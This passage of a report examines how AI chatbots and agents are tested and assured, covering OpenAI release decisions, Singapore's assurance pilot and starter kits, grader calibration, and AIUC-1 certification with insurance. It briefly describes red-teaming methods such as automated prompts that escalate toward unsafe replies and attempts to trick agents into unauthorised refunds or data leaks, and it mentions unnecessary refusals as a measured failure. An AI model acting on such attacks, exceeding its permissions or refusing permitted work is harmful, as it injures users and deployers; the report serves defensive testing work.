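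Lawsuits give a company a reason to test but also a reason not to keep candid records. The states accuse OpenAI of testing too little, so a thorough record of tests would be valuable in court. But a record of a manager overruling a worried tester would help the plaintiffs, much as a published bias audit can help a rejected job applicant in New York. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer that testers not write down their doubts.

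### Who can stop a release

OpenAI has already had to apply its new rules to models that did worse on the new tests. In November 2025, the tests for mental health and emotional reliance were part of a release review, and GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower on both than the version it replaced. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) describes simulated conversations that OpenAI ran in August 2026, in which the user's messages respond to the model's answers. The share of acceptable messages about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model for paying users, which means the share of unacceptable messages tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%.

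| Release | Tests before launch | Trials with real users | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Good scores, uneasy experts | Users liked it | Released, then withdrawn within days |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health fell from 94.4% to 88.3%, emotional reliance from 98.6% to 94.5% | Mental health slightly better, emotional reliance slightly worse, both uncertain | Released |
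| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1% | No increase in undesired answers | Released |

In all three cases OpenAI released the model despite a warning from its own tests. The later decisions are easier to defend, because by then the trials with real users measured harmful answers as well as popularity. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult, and in the British trial of medical chatbots described earlier, results with simulated patients poorly predicted results with real ones. Delaying GPT-5.6 Sol would also have left users with worse answers to other questions, because it made far fewer factual errors than its predecessor and gave better health advice.

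But finding no increase in a live trial is weak evidence if the trial included only a few people in distress. OpenAI gave no figures for the August trial alongside the test scores, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed. It also runs most of its published tests on the model without ChatGPT's filters and other safeguards. This makes the tests stricter, but they don't measure the full system that a distressed person uses.

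The next major model raised no such conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations. These included conversations that reveal the user may be suicidal only when read as a whole. OpenAI also tested Astra with a safeguard that collects warning signs across a person's conversations, which could help with the problem that Kempermann and her colleagues identified. After an incident with its AI agents, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that can block a model even from wide use by its own staff.

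OpenAI has partly changed how it balances safety and engagement. It now reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, which presumably reduces use a little, and its safety researchers can study how new models respond to real conversations before a launch. But OpenAI does not appear to have published who can block a release over users' mental health, or what test result would block one. It could decide before each test how large a fall in the score would stop the launch, then publish that limit and the number of relevant conversations in the live trial.

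## Singapore's programme pairing companies with outside testers

OpenAI can test ChatGPT using its own researchers and more than a million user conversations. A hospital or an airport that launches a chatbot usually has neither, so it would have to hire outside testers. Singapore's government has tried to create a market for this kind of testing without requiring anyone to buy it. In February 2025, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's digital economy agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that used generative AI with specialist firms that would test their systems.

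The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 deployers and 16 testing firms, with applications from ten industries. About half of the organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States. Each application had to use a large language model or a similar model and be live or about to go live. The tests had to be technical, not a review of the company's procedures, and cover the finished application. The tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application.

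Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them only in beta or with a limited group of users. Twelve served a company's own staff, and five served customers or the public. Five of the "deployers" were vendors that intended to supply their applications to other businesses, so a single test could not cover every setting where those applications would run.

IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how companies choose which risks to test for and how they design the tests, and did not ask to see the results. Not asking for results probably made companies more willing to take part, but it also means the pilot produced much better evidence about testing methods than about the safety of the applications.

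### What the testers did

Each deployer listed the risks that worried it most, and the testers examined some of them. Inaccurate or incomplete answers were the most common concern, followed by breaches of industry rules and harmful content. Standard Chartered, a bank, worried that an application for drafting emails to wealthy clients would break the rules on investment advice. Fourtitude, which makes chatbots for public agencies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. MIND Interview, which makes software for screening job candidates, measured bias with impact ratios by sex and race, the measure New York City requires.

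The testers got their questions in four ways, and many combined them:

| Source of test questions | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated unusual situations | 10 | Resaro added errors and missing values to 100 typical queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant |
| Questions specific to the application | 9 | Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document behind a road-safety chatbot |
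| Red teaming | 7 | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal confidential information |
| Public benchmarks | 5 | AIDX ran general content-safety tests on a health chatbot |

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Past records were scarce, and confidentiality rules sometimes prevented testers from accessing the data or even the application. Most pairs used only a few hundred test cases because deciding what to test had taken so much time.

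Many tests took the two teams 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $7,500 to $15,000. A bank could easily afford this, but a small shop with a refund chatbot might not think it worthwhile.

### Colonoscopy summaries at a hospital

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the lab report on any tissue removed. The application drafts a summary for the doctor and uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should next be examined. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the application.

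The hospital worried about wrong facts and about advice that departed from the guidelines. It also wasn't sure it could trust its existing automated test, which used an off-the-shelf score for summary quality. The test's reliability mattered because the hospital hoped eventually to use the application without a person checking every summary. A general score may count all facts equally. A summary that got seven of eight facts right but reported two polyps instead of six would then score 87.5%, although the number of polyps can determine how soon the patient needs another examination.

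SoftServe used about 100 anonymised past cases for which the hospital's experts had prepared correct answers. The hospital changed the application's prompt so that it listed eight key facts in a fixed format. Simple programs could then make four comparisons:

1. Do the application's facts match the experts' facts?
2. Does its recommendation match the experts' recommendation?
3. Are its facts consistent with each other? If it found no adenomas (growths that can become cancerous), it shouldn't give a size for the largest one.
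4. Does its recommendation follow from its own facts under the guidelines, which SoftServe had translated into code?

In some cases the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong, because several findings can lead to the same recommendation. A test of the recommendations alone would have counted these cases as successes, but the same error could lead to bad advice for another patient. SoftServe's code left out some unusual situations, so a mismatch didn't always mean that the application was wrong. The pilot did not include a planned fifth check of whether the experts' own answers were consistent with the guidelines.

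The error rate is confidential, and it would also be imprecise. If the application had got 95 of 100 recommendations right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. With the same success rate on 1,000 cases, the number the case study suggests for estimating real-world accuracy, the range would be about 93% to 96%.

The work took the hospital and SoftServe about 30 hours. The only change the case study reports is the new prompt, which the hospital wrote to make the test possible. The case study also suggests improvements, such as showing the sentence from which the application took each fact and sending low-confidence summaries to a doctor, but does not report whether the hospital adopted them. Somebody would need to test the confidence scores too, since a language model can give a wrong summary a high score.

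### An airport chatbot with two testers

AskMax is a chatbot that answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport at Singapore's Changi Airport. PRISM Eval, one of two testing firms that worked with the airport's operator, tried to provoke harmful replies in six categories, including misinformation, hate and illegal activity. Its software sends a prompt, has a language model score how unsafe the reply is, and uses the score to write a more effective prompt. This can uncover weaknesses that people writing prompts by hand would miss. However, because the method measures what a persistent attacker can achieve, it doesn't show how often ordinary travellers receive harmful replies.

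Guardrails AI simulated more ordinary users. The airport's staff helped describe different kinds of users, then people and language models wrote many questions for each kind. The firm looked for invented facts, toxic content and unnecessary refusals. It measured unnecessary refusals as the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered, given its job and its documents. NIST's pilot also penalised applications that said too little, but it used human testers.

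Neither the pilot's main report nor IMDA's later account of the case gives a failure rate for AskMax or describes any change to the application. The two firms also tested mostly for different risks, so the case can't show whether independent testers would reach the same result. The organisers could have found out by having two firms separately test the same application for the same risk.

### Choosing risks and building test data

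IMDA turned the lessons of the pilot into voluntary guidelines. After more than 60 companies commented in a consultation, it published version 1.0 of the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* in January 2026. The kit covers five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts that try to override an application's safeguards.

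A company first lists the ways people will use the application and asks which of the five risks could cause serious harm. It should consider whether users are vulnerable, whether a person reviews the output and what other systems the application can reach. For the refund chatbot, the main risk would be inaccurate answers. If the chatbot can look up orders, it could also reveal one customer's address to another. Biased decisions would matter more if the chatbot decided who gets a refund than if it only explained the policy.

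The company then tests the finished application, with its filters, instructions and documents in place, using prompts that resemble what users will type. These should include spelling mistakes, confusing questions and requests from both novices and experts. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a chatbot passes all 50 prompts, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6%.

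The guidelines understate how many prompts it takes to find rare failures. In the pilot's main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrote that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts, and IMDA repeats the figure. But the chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 random prompts is only about 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

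When a company doesn't have enough real questions, it can have a language model write more, either from a few examples or from the application's documents. Questions based on documents are easy to produce and come with answers, but they tend to cover only what the documents cover. For example, a customer may ask about a gift bought in another country, which the policy doesn't mention. IMDA therefore also recommends questions outside the application's subject, to check that the application declines to answer and doesn't make something up.

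IMDA also recommends testing the parts of the application, either separately or by switching one off and measuring the difference. If the refund chatbot gives a wrong answer, a tester can check whether the search software found the right page and whether the model reported it accurately. Right answers are worth checking too, because the chatbot may have retrieved an irrelevant page and defaulted to the usual thirty-day limit. Its answer would then be wrong as soon as the shop changed its policy.

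### Grading the answers

Testers in the pilot relied mostly on human reviewers and language models, each of which graded answers for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications. About ten testers used fixed rules written in code. All three kinds of grader make mistakes:

| Grader | Good at | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Specialist judgement and unusual cases | Slow, expensive, and experts can disagree |
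| Rules in code | Numbers, dates and multiple-choice answers | Marks a correct answer wrong if the wording differs |
| Language model | Large numbers of free-text answers | May favour longer answers, change its verdict between runs or miss subtle harm |

To grade a long answer, a tester can split it into separate claims and check each one. IMDA's example happens to be a reply about returning headphones. The tester then calculates two measures:

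precision = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

completeness = correct claims in the answer ÷ claims in the expected answer

Suppose the shop's correct answer contains five claims, and the chatbot makes four, of which three are right. Its precision is 75% and its completeness is 60%. Neither figure shows whether the chatbot left out a minor detail or the rule that the headphones must be unopened.

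The grader's instructions matter as much as the scoring formula. The pilot's main report warns that a "faithfulness" score can mean either that the documents support a claim or only that they don't contradict it. A chatbot answer that invents a free collection service the policy never mentions would fail under the first definition but pass under the second.

### Checking the automated grader

Before relying on a language model as a grader, testers calibrate it against experts. The experts label a sample of answers as good or bad and write down their reasons. The testers compare these labels with the grader's and rewrite its instructions where the two differ. They then check the grader on new answers, because instructions written to fix one set of mistakes may not work on others.

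Suppose experts and an automated grader both mark 1,000 of the refund chatbot's answers:

| | Experts: bad | Experts: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: bad | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Grader: good | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The grader agrees with the experts 95.2% of the time, barely more than the 95% that a grader would reach by approving every answer and finding no faults. The shop should instead judge the grader by the share of bad answers it catches (80%) and the share of good answers it wrongly flags (4%).

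The grader also reports a failure rate of 7.8%, while the experts found 5%. Testers can correct for this if they know both error rates:

true failure rate = (share flagged − share of good answers flagged) ÷ (share of bad answers caught − share of good answers flagged)

Here that is (7.8% − 4%) ÷ (80% − 4%) = 5%. The correction works only while the grader's error rates stay the same. If the shop changes the chatbot's model or begins selling furniture, the grader may make different mistakes, so the experts need to label a new sample.

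Leigh Bates of PwC, one of the pilot's testing firms, warned in the main report that a grader may be biased if it uses the same model as the application it grades, or one from the same family. This bias would be hard to notice without experts, because both models could make the same mistake. Bates added that PwC had not yet seen it in its own tests.

Experts are therefore still necessary, and many testers underestimated how much expert time they would need. At Changi General Hospital, busy clinicians had to write the correct answers, explain unusual cases and judge each later improvement. The deployer has to supply this time, which the testing firm's bill doesn't include.

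### Deciding what score is good enough

IMDA does not set a universal pass mark, because an error in a poetry application matters less than one in a medical chatbot. It recommends that companies set their own thresholds before testing, so that they can't adjust them to fit the results. They may revise a threshold afterwards if they can justify it, for instance because a person now checks the output. Allowing revisions is sensible, but it also gives a manager who wants to launch on time a way to lower the threshold. Recording the original and revised thresholds, along with the reason for the change, would make this harder to hide.

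Some failures, such as replies that break the law or encourage self-harm, should have a threshold of zero. If one appears in the test, the company fixes the problem and tests again. Passing only means that the application handled the known examples.

For less serious failures, a company can compare the application with the staff who used to do the job, a competing product, the underlying model or an earlier version. Comparing it with staff is often the most useful for a deployer, but somebody has to measure how often the staff are wrong. Comparing it with an earlier version is easier, but that version may have been bad.

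Litmus, a service from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), tests government applications with 1,600 prompts. By default, 95% of the replies must be safe, so an application that faced all 1,600 prompts could pass with 80 unsafe replies. However, a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialist advice, requires an investigation whatever the overall score.

### From the pilot to a lasting programme

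At the end of the pilot, participants asked for more training, common standards, accreditation of testers and cheaper automated tools. IMDA and the foundation have since worked on all four. They are adding the guidelines' tests to Moonshot, the foundation's free testing software, and in July 2025 they opened the Global AI Assurance Sandbox to continue pairing companies with testers. Europe's regulatory sandboxes instead pair companies with a supervising authority. MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025) reports that the new sandbox added AI agents, data leaks and attacks through prompts to the pilot's scope, and that regulators could also take part.

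By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). This total probably includes the 17 from the pilot, because the foundation described 13 case studies as its latest. If so, the programme added about 13 applications in ten months, compared with 17 in the few months of the pilot. The new applications include a legal research tool, a chatbot that gives emotional support to children, and a voice system that trains medical students.

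Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes the standard's aim as making results more reproducible and easier to compare. A pilot participant from the testing firm AIDX had asked for this, and the main report summarises the goal as "same system, two testers = same outcome".

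A standard can help two firms get similar results for the same chatbot by specifying how many times to repeat a prompt or how to check a grader. But a score of 95% at a hospital still wouldn't mean the same as 95% at an airport, because the questions, harms and users differ. TechEdt's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a proposed index that rates an application on a five-level scale for each quality that matters in its use. Managers would find these levels simpler to read than raw scores, but they could easily assume that level four in a shop is as safe as level four in a hospital.

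### Accrediting the testers

In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit firms that test generative AI. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks a firm's methods against guidelines such as the Starter Kit and reviews its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation has since launched the scheme with a first batch of accredited firms. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists the scheme among three initiatives that IMDA announced on 14 October.

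Accreditation helps a hospital that can't judge a tester's skill itself. But the foundation warns that an accredited tester's report covers only a defined set of risks at the time of the test. It doesn't cover differences between deployments, problems with connected systems or later updates. A shop that buys a chatbot with such a report would still need to check that the chatbot describes the shop's refund policy correctly.

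The published criteria also focus on competence and include little about independence. A deployer chooses and usually pays its tester, so a testing firm that finds too many faults could lose customers, as New York's auditors could. The foundation could reduce this problem by retesting a few of the applications each firm has tested every year before renewing the firm's accreditation.

### Testing AI agents

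IMDA's second starter kit concerns AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Only three of the pilot's 17 applications used a language model to direct this kind of work. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* reports that the *Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability*, published in October 2026, has four steps, including identifying risks, designing tests and analysing the results. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit followed cases of agents acting in unintended ways, and that it has testers check which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what it decided.

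These checks matter because an agent can do harm while reaching a correct result. Suppose the shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that can pay refunds. The agent correctly tells a customer that her 40 dollars are on the way, but it may also have opened another customer's account to find the order, or sent the payment twice. A grader that read only the conversation would miss either error, so the tester needs a log of every action and a copy of the payment system where mistakes affect no real customers.

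### Whether companies would pay for it

The participating companies volunteered, so they were probably more careful than others. The public accounts come from these participants and the organisers, who all benefit if the programme looks successful. Testing firms have little reason to publicise tests that found nothing useful, nor deployers to publish high failure rates. Singapore left the results private and found willing participants, whereas New York got few audits when it required employers to publish their results. But because Singapore's results are private, outsiders can't tell how many faults the tests found or how many the companies fixed.

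The pilot's main report illustrates its list of requests with quotations from four people, who all work for testing firms. Standards and accreditation would help such firms sell their services, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that deployers want to buy those services. At least five of the six firms that showed early interest in accreditation had also tested in the pilot.

There are some signs that deployers want outside testing. Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS all took part in the pilot and appear again among the 13 newer case studies, each with a different testing firm. They presumably found the first test worth the effort. But they returned through the same programme, and the foundation does not appear to have published how many companies have since hired a tester without its help.

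Vendors that sell to other businesses may have the strongest reason to hire outside testers. A hospital or bank could refuse to buy an application until an accredited firm had tested it, and one report could help the vendor win many customers. But buyers would need to see the failure rates, and the pilot let participants keep those private.

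## Insurers and certifiers that test AI agents

A testing firm in Singapore's programme can report a high failure rate to its client and no one else. An insurer that pays for the failures needs to know the rate, and it can charge more or refuse cover until the client fixes the faults. Some companies expect this to make testing routine without any law requiring it. The best documented of these companies is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that wrote a standard for AI agents, tests agents against it and arranges insurance for those that pass. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported in September 2026 that it had raised $40 million.

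### What the standard requires

AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* and the July 2026 version of its standard, AIUC-1, to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That version has 51 requirements, many of which are for documents, such as a plan for dealing with a harmful answer. Six require third-party tests at least every three months. The testers check whether hostile inputs can trick the agent and whether it produces harmful answers, strays outside its job, invents facts, or uses its tools without permission. They also test for risks that the company has listed for its own deployment.

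One of AIUC's examples is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company would show the settings that restrict the agent to approved payment tools, the transaction limits and the log of every payment request. Human approval of sensitive payments is only a supplementary control. A tester would then try to make the agent pay refunds it shouldn't, and the report would record the pass criteria, faults, fixes and retest. The online shop would need something close to this if it replaced its refund chatbot with an agent.

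Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps close them. It then runs its tests, and an outside auditor examines the evidence. Sigman works for one such auditor, Schellman, which says it was the first AIUC authorised (Schellman, 2026). BSI offers the same kind of audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. AIUC issues the certificate, retests the agent every quarter and requires a new audit every year.

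Between the quarterly tests, the standard relies on the company to test its own changes. The company also decides which changes need formal approval, so it could treat a new model version as routine and run it for almost three months before an outsider tested it. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is more specific and lists changes that should trigger a reassessment, including a new model version, a new system prompt and a higher transaction limit.

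### Who has a certificate or a policy

In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced the first insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers financial losses from invented answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* attributes the claim that the policy is the first to the company, and says "leading insurers" provide the cover but doesn't name them. AIUC had earlier claimed that its policies would cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

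ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. The announcement doesn't give the number of failures. Even if an agent passed all 417 tests in one category, its true failure rate on similar inputs could be about 0.7%.

ElevenLabs also says its platform runs more than three million agents, which answer questions for many different businesses. Fewer than 6,000 tests can't have checked what each agent says about its own company's prices or refund rules. ElevenLabs partly acknowledges this, saying that agents built on its platform are "up to 75%" of the way to certification. Customers have to complete the rest. One customer, whose agent answers questions about properties, did so in four weeks.

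Intercom, which makes a customer-service agent, is also certified, according to Plushcap's *Intercom achieves AIUC-1 certification*. So is the automation company UiPath, according to AI Era's *AIUC-1*. AIUC also has competitors in insurance. The Canadian firm Armilla AI sells cover for AI errors on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and evaluates models itself, according to *Armilla AI*, published by Lloyd's.

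### How a test could pay for itself

An insurer sets a premium high enough to cover the losses it expects, its running costs and its profit:

premium = expected yearly loss ÷ (1 − share of the premium for costs and profit)

Suppose that share is 35%. A vendor runs refund agents for hundreds of shops, and an untested agent has a 4% chance each year of a failure that costs $5 million. Testing and repairs cost $80,000 a year and halve the chance of failure. A small shop's agent has the same chances of failure, but a failure would cost only $100,000.

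| | Expected yearly loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, untested | $200,000 | about $308,000 |
| Vendor, tested and repaired | $100,000 | about $154,000 |
| Shop, untested | $4,000 | about $6,200 |
| Shop, tested and repaired | $2,000 | about $3,100 |

The vendor spends $80,000 and saves $154,000. The shop would save about $3,100, so it would need a far cheaper test, perhaps one that the vendor wrote and the shop's staff could run in an afternoon.

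The vendor's saving depends on the insurer trusting the test results. If the insurer gave the same 10% discount for any certificate, the vendor would save only $31,000, less than the testing cost, although it would still have fewer failures.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC's founders told an interviewer who had invested in their company that insurers could use red-teaming results in their pricing models to make up for missing records of past losses. These results are useful for comparing two agents, but to predict losses, the insurer also has to estimate how many attacks will happen and what each failure will cost. Neither AIUC nor ElevenLabs appears to have published a premium or shown that a test result changed one.

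### What happened with fires, boilers and cyberattacks

AIUC's founders trace their idea to Philadelphia in 1752, where Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company inspected houses and set rules for building them. Boiler insurance is a clearer example. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. An engineer could see a corroded plate, the same fault was dangerous in any factory, and nobody doubted what had caused an explosion. States later wrote engineers' safety rules for boilers into law, so insurers didn't have to persuade every owner.

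Insurers also backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, as AI companies pay AIUC. A laboratory can test one lamp and learn a lot about thousands of identical ones. But two customers who buy the same voice agent will set it up differently, so a test of one customer's agent is weaker evidence about the other's.

Cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches, is the closest comparison. Early policies often didn't mention computers, and AIUC's founders say that insurers and customers spent years in court over what was covered. Once insurers sold separate cyber policies, they could have rewarded good security with lower premiums, but many made little attempt to measure it. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined policies that insurers had filed with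 American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, while others relied mainly on a company's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for particular security measures, which they learned about from questionnaires. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) concluded that insurance had improved security less than policymakers hoped.

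Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, caused insurers heavy losses around 2020. Insurers then raised premiums, and many began to refuse cover to companies that didn't require a second proof of identity at login. So insurers can change what companies do, but in this case they acted only after losing a lot of money. They also chose a measure that is easy to check, since they can ask on a form whether staff need a code to log in. They can't find out that way whether an agent gives the right answer about opened headphones.

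### Insurers that exclude AI losses

While AIUC and Armilla sell AI cover, some large insurers want to avoid it. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked American regulators to let them limit their liability for claims involving AI systems such as chatbots, according to S&P Global, which cites the Financial Times. Even if regulators agree, it would remain unclear how many policies will include these limits. TPI Media Group also found insurers divided, and quoted Phil Dawson of Armilla, who said the whole point of advanced AI is to replace human help and oversight.

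An exclusion could give a deployer a stronger reason to test. If the shop's ordinary liability policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for the agent's mistakes even though nobody tested the agent or priced the risk. If the policy excludes those mistakes, the shop would pay for them itself. It could then test the agent more carefully, limit what the agent does, or buy separate cover from an insurer that demands a test.

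But this works only if the shop notices the exclusion and has something to lose. A company with few assets could keep using a bad agent, go bankrupt after a serious failure and leave its victims unpaid. Large companies may find the available cover too small to influence them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts available cover at $9 million to $50 million per policy, while Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit.

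### Why AI failures are hard to insure

Swiss Re could compare Waymo's cars with a long record of claims against human drivers, but insurers have no such record for AI agents. AIUC's founders say that many companies absorb small AI losses without telling an insurer, and that any figures from before modern language models would be of little use. But *Insurance moves* (Bolivar, 2026) reported that one in five insured companies had already filed a claim related to AI. To set a price, insurers would also need to know the size of each loss and how many agents were running without trouble.

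Insurers also face the risk that clients using the same model will all fail at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all the clients use the same model and one bad update makes every agent fail, the average loss is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a single $1 billion loss about once a century. The insurer would need far more capital, or a low limit on what it pays for any one event. Certifying each client with the same tests wouldn't solve this, because the tests would miss the same fault everywhere. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

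In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, AIUC co-founder Dattani (2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, for the companies that develop the most advanced models. The members would enforce standards on each other and review each other's incidents. They would have good reason to share information because each would help pay for the others' failures. But if all their models had the same fault, they would all need payouts at once.

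Companies also buy liability insurance only if they expect somebody to sue them successfully. Air Canada's chatbot cost it about 812 dollars, too little for an airline to need insurance. A job applicant who never learns that software rejected her can't make a claim, so an insurer has no loss to prevent, however unfair the software is. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) argues that the law must change before companies will be held responsible for what their agents do without permission. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) summarises a paper about harder cases, in which many individually harmless agents cause damage together, or the person behind an agent is anonymous or has no money. Alston proposes automatic penalties backed by bonds, so that money would be available before anyone is harmed.

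### When the customer chooses the certifier

A vendor that pays for its own certificate has a reason to look for one that is easy to get. Suppose two certifiers charge the same fee, but one passes 60% of agents and the other passes 95%. If buyers only check that a vendor has a certificate, most vendors will choose the second certifier, and the first will have to become more lenient or lose customers.

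Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, finds this problem in several parts of AIUC's scheme. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools and data to include. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In Singapore, by contrast, a non-profit government subsidiary accredits the testers. Zeltser compares AIUC's arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and often got ratings that were too high.

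There are other signs that AIUC and its customers are close. Before AIUC tests companies, it advises them on how to pass. AI Era's page also lists ElevenLabs as a technical contributor to the standard that ElevenLabs then met. Companies with practical experience can improve a standard, but they can also steer it towards what their products already do.

AIUC's founders reply that credit-rating agencies didn't pay when their ratings were wrong, whereas AIUC would lose money if certified agents failed. How much this difference matters depends on the share of each claim AIUC pays. Traditional insurers back its policies, and Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1* mentions Lloyd's of London. If those insurers pay most of the claims while AIUC earns fees for certificates, the insurers have a stronger reason than AIUC to insist on a strict test. They could check AIUC's work by retesting a sample of certified agents,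 and by comparing claims from agents that passed easily with claims from those that barely passed.

Buyers could also keep the standard strict. Sensiba says more than 250 security leaders from large companies support AIUC-1. Many of them presumably buy agents as well as build them, and a buyer gains nothing from a certificate that every vendor can get.

### What buyers ask for

Buyers' demands may spread testing faster than insurance does, because a vendor that can't answer a large customer's questions may lose the sale. Sigman reports that large companies increasingly ask about AI governance when choosing vendors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to check that a buyer's procurement policies and contracts state its audit requirements for vendors, and that someone follows up on the audit findings.

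Vendors like certificates that many buyers accept, because answering a different questionnaire for every customer is expensive. Software companies already use SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a company's security and related controls under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a product that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The partnership could spread AIUC-1 quickly, because many vendors already pay for a SOC 2 report every year.

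Buyers may also ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* explains that the standard sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving such a system. A certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits during that time, according to StartISO's *Module 5*. The certifiers are more independent than AIUC's auditors because outside accreditation bodies oversee them. India's accreditation board, NABCB, assesses certifiers using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which requires them to keep the authority to refuse or suspend a certificate.

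A company could deserve this certificate and still have a bad chatbot, just as a hospital with the Joint Commission's certificate could have a bad sepsis alert. An auditor could correctly certify the vendor's list of risks, staff training and yearly reviews without asking the refund chatbot any questions. But a good process makes testing more likely to continue after the person who started it leaves.

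AIUC-1 comes closer to context-specific evaluation because it includes tests of a particular agent, but the vendor usually holds the certificate. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a buyer has configured and controlled the system properly for its own use. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. The shop could also ask on its own procurement form how many of 200 refund questions, written by its staff, the finished agent answered correctly.

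## American laws and agreements that call for outside AI auditors

Vendors buy AIUC-1 certificates because customers may ask for them, but an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California has written rules for AI auditors, Virginia is studying whether to license them, and six companies promised the White House in September 2026 that they would bring in outside auditors. Most of these measures concern the few companies that train frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, and do much less for a hospital or shop that uses a finished system.

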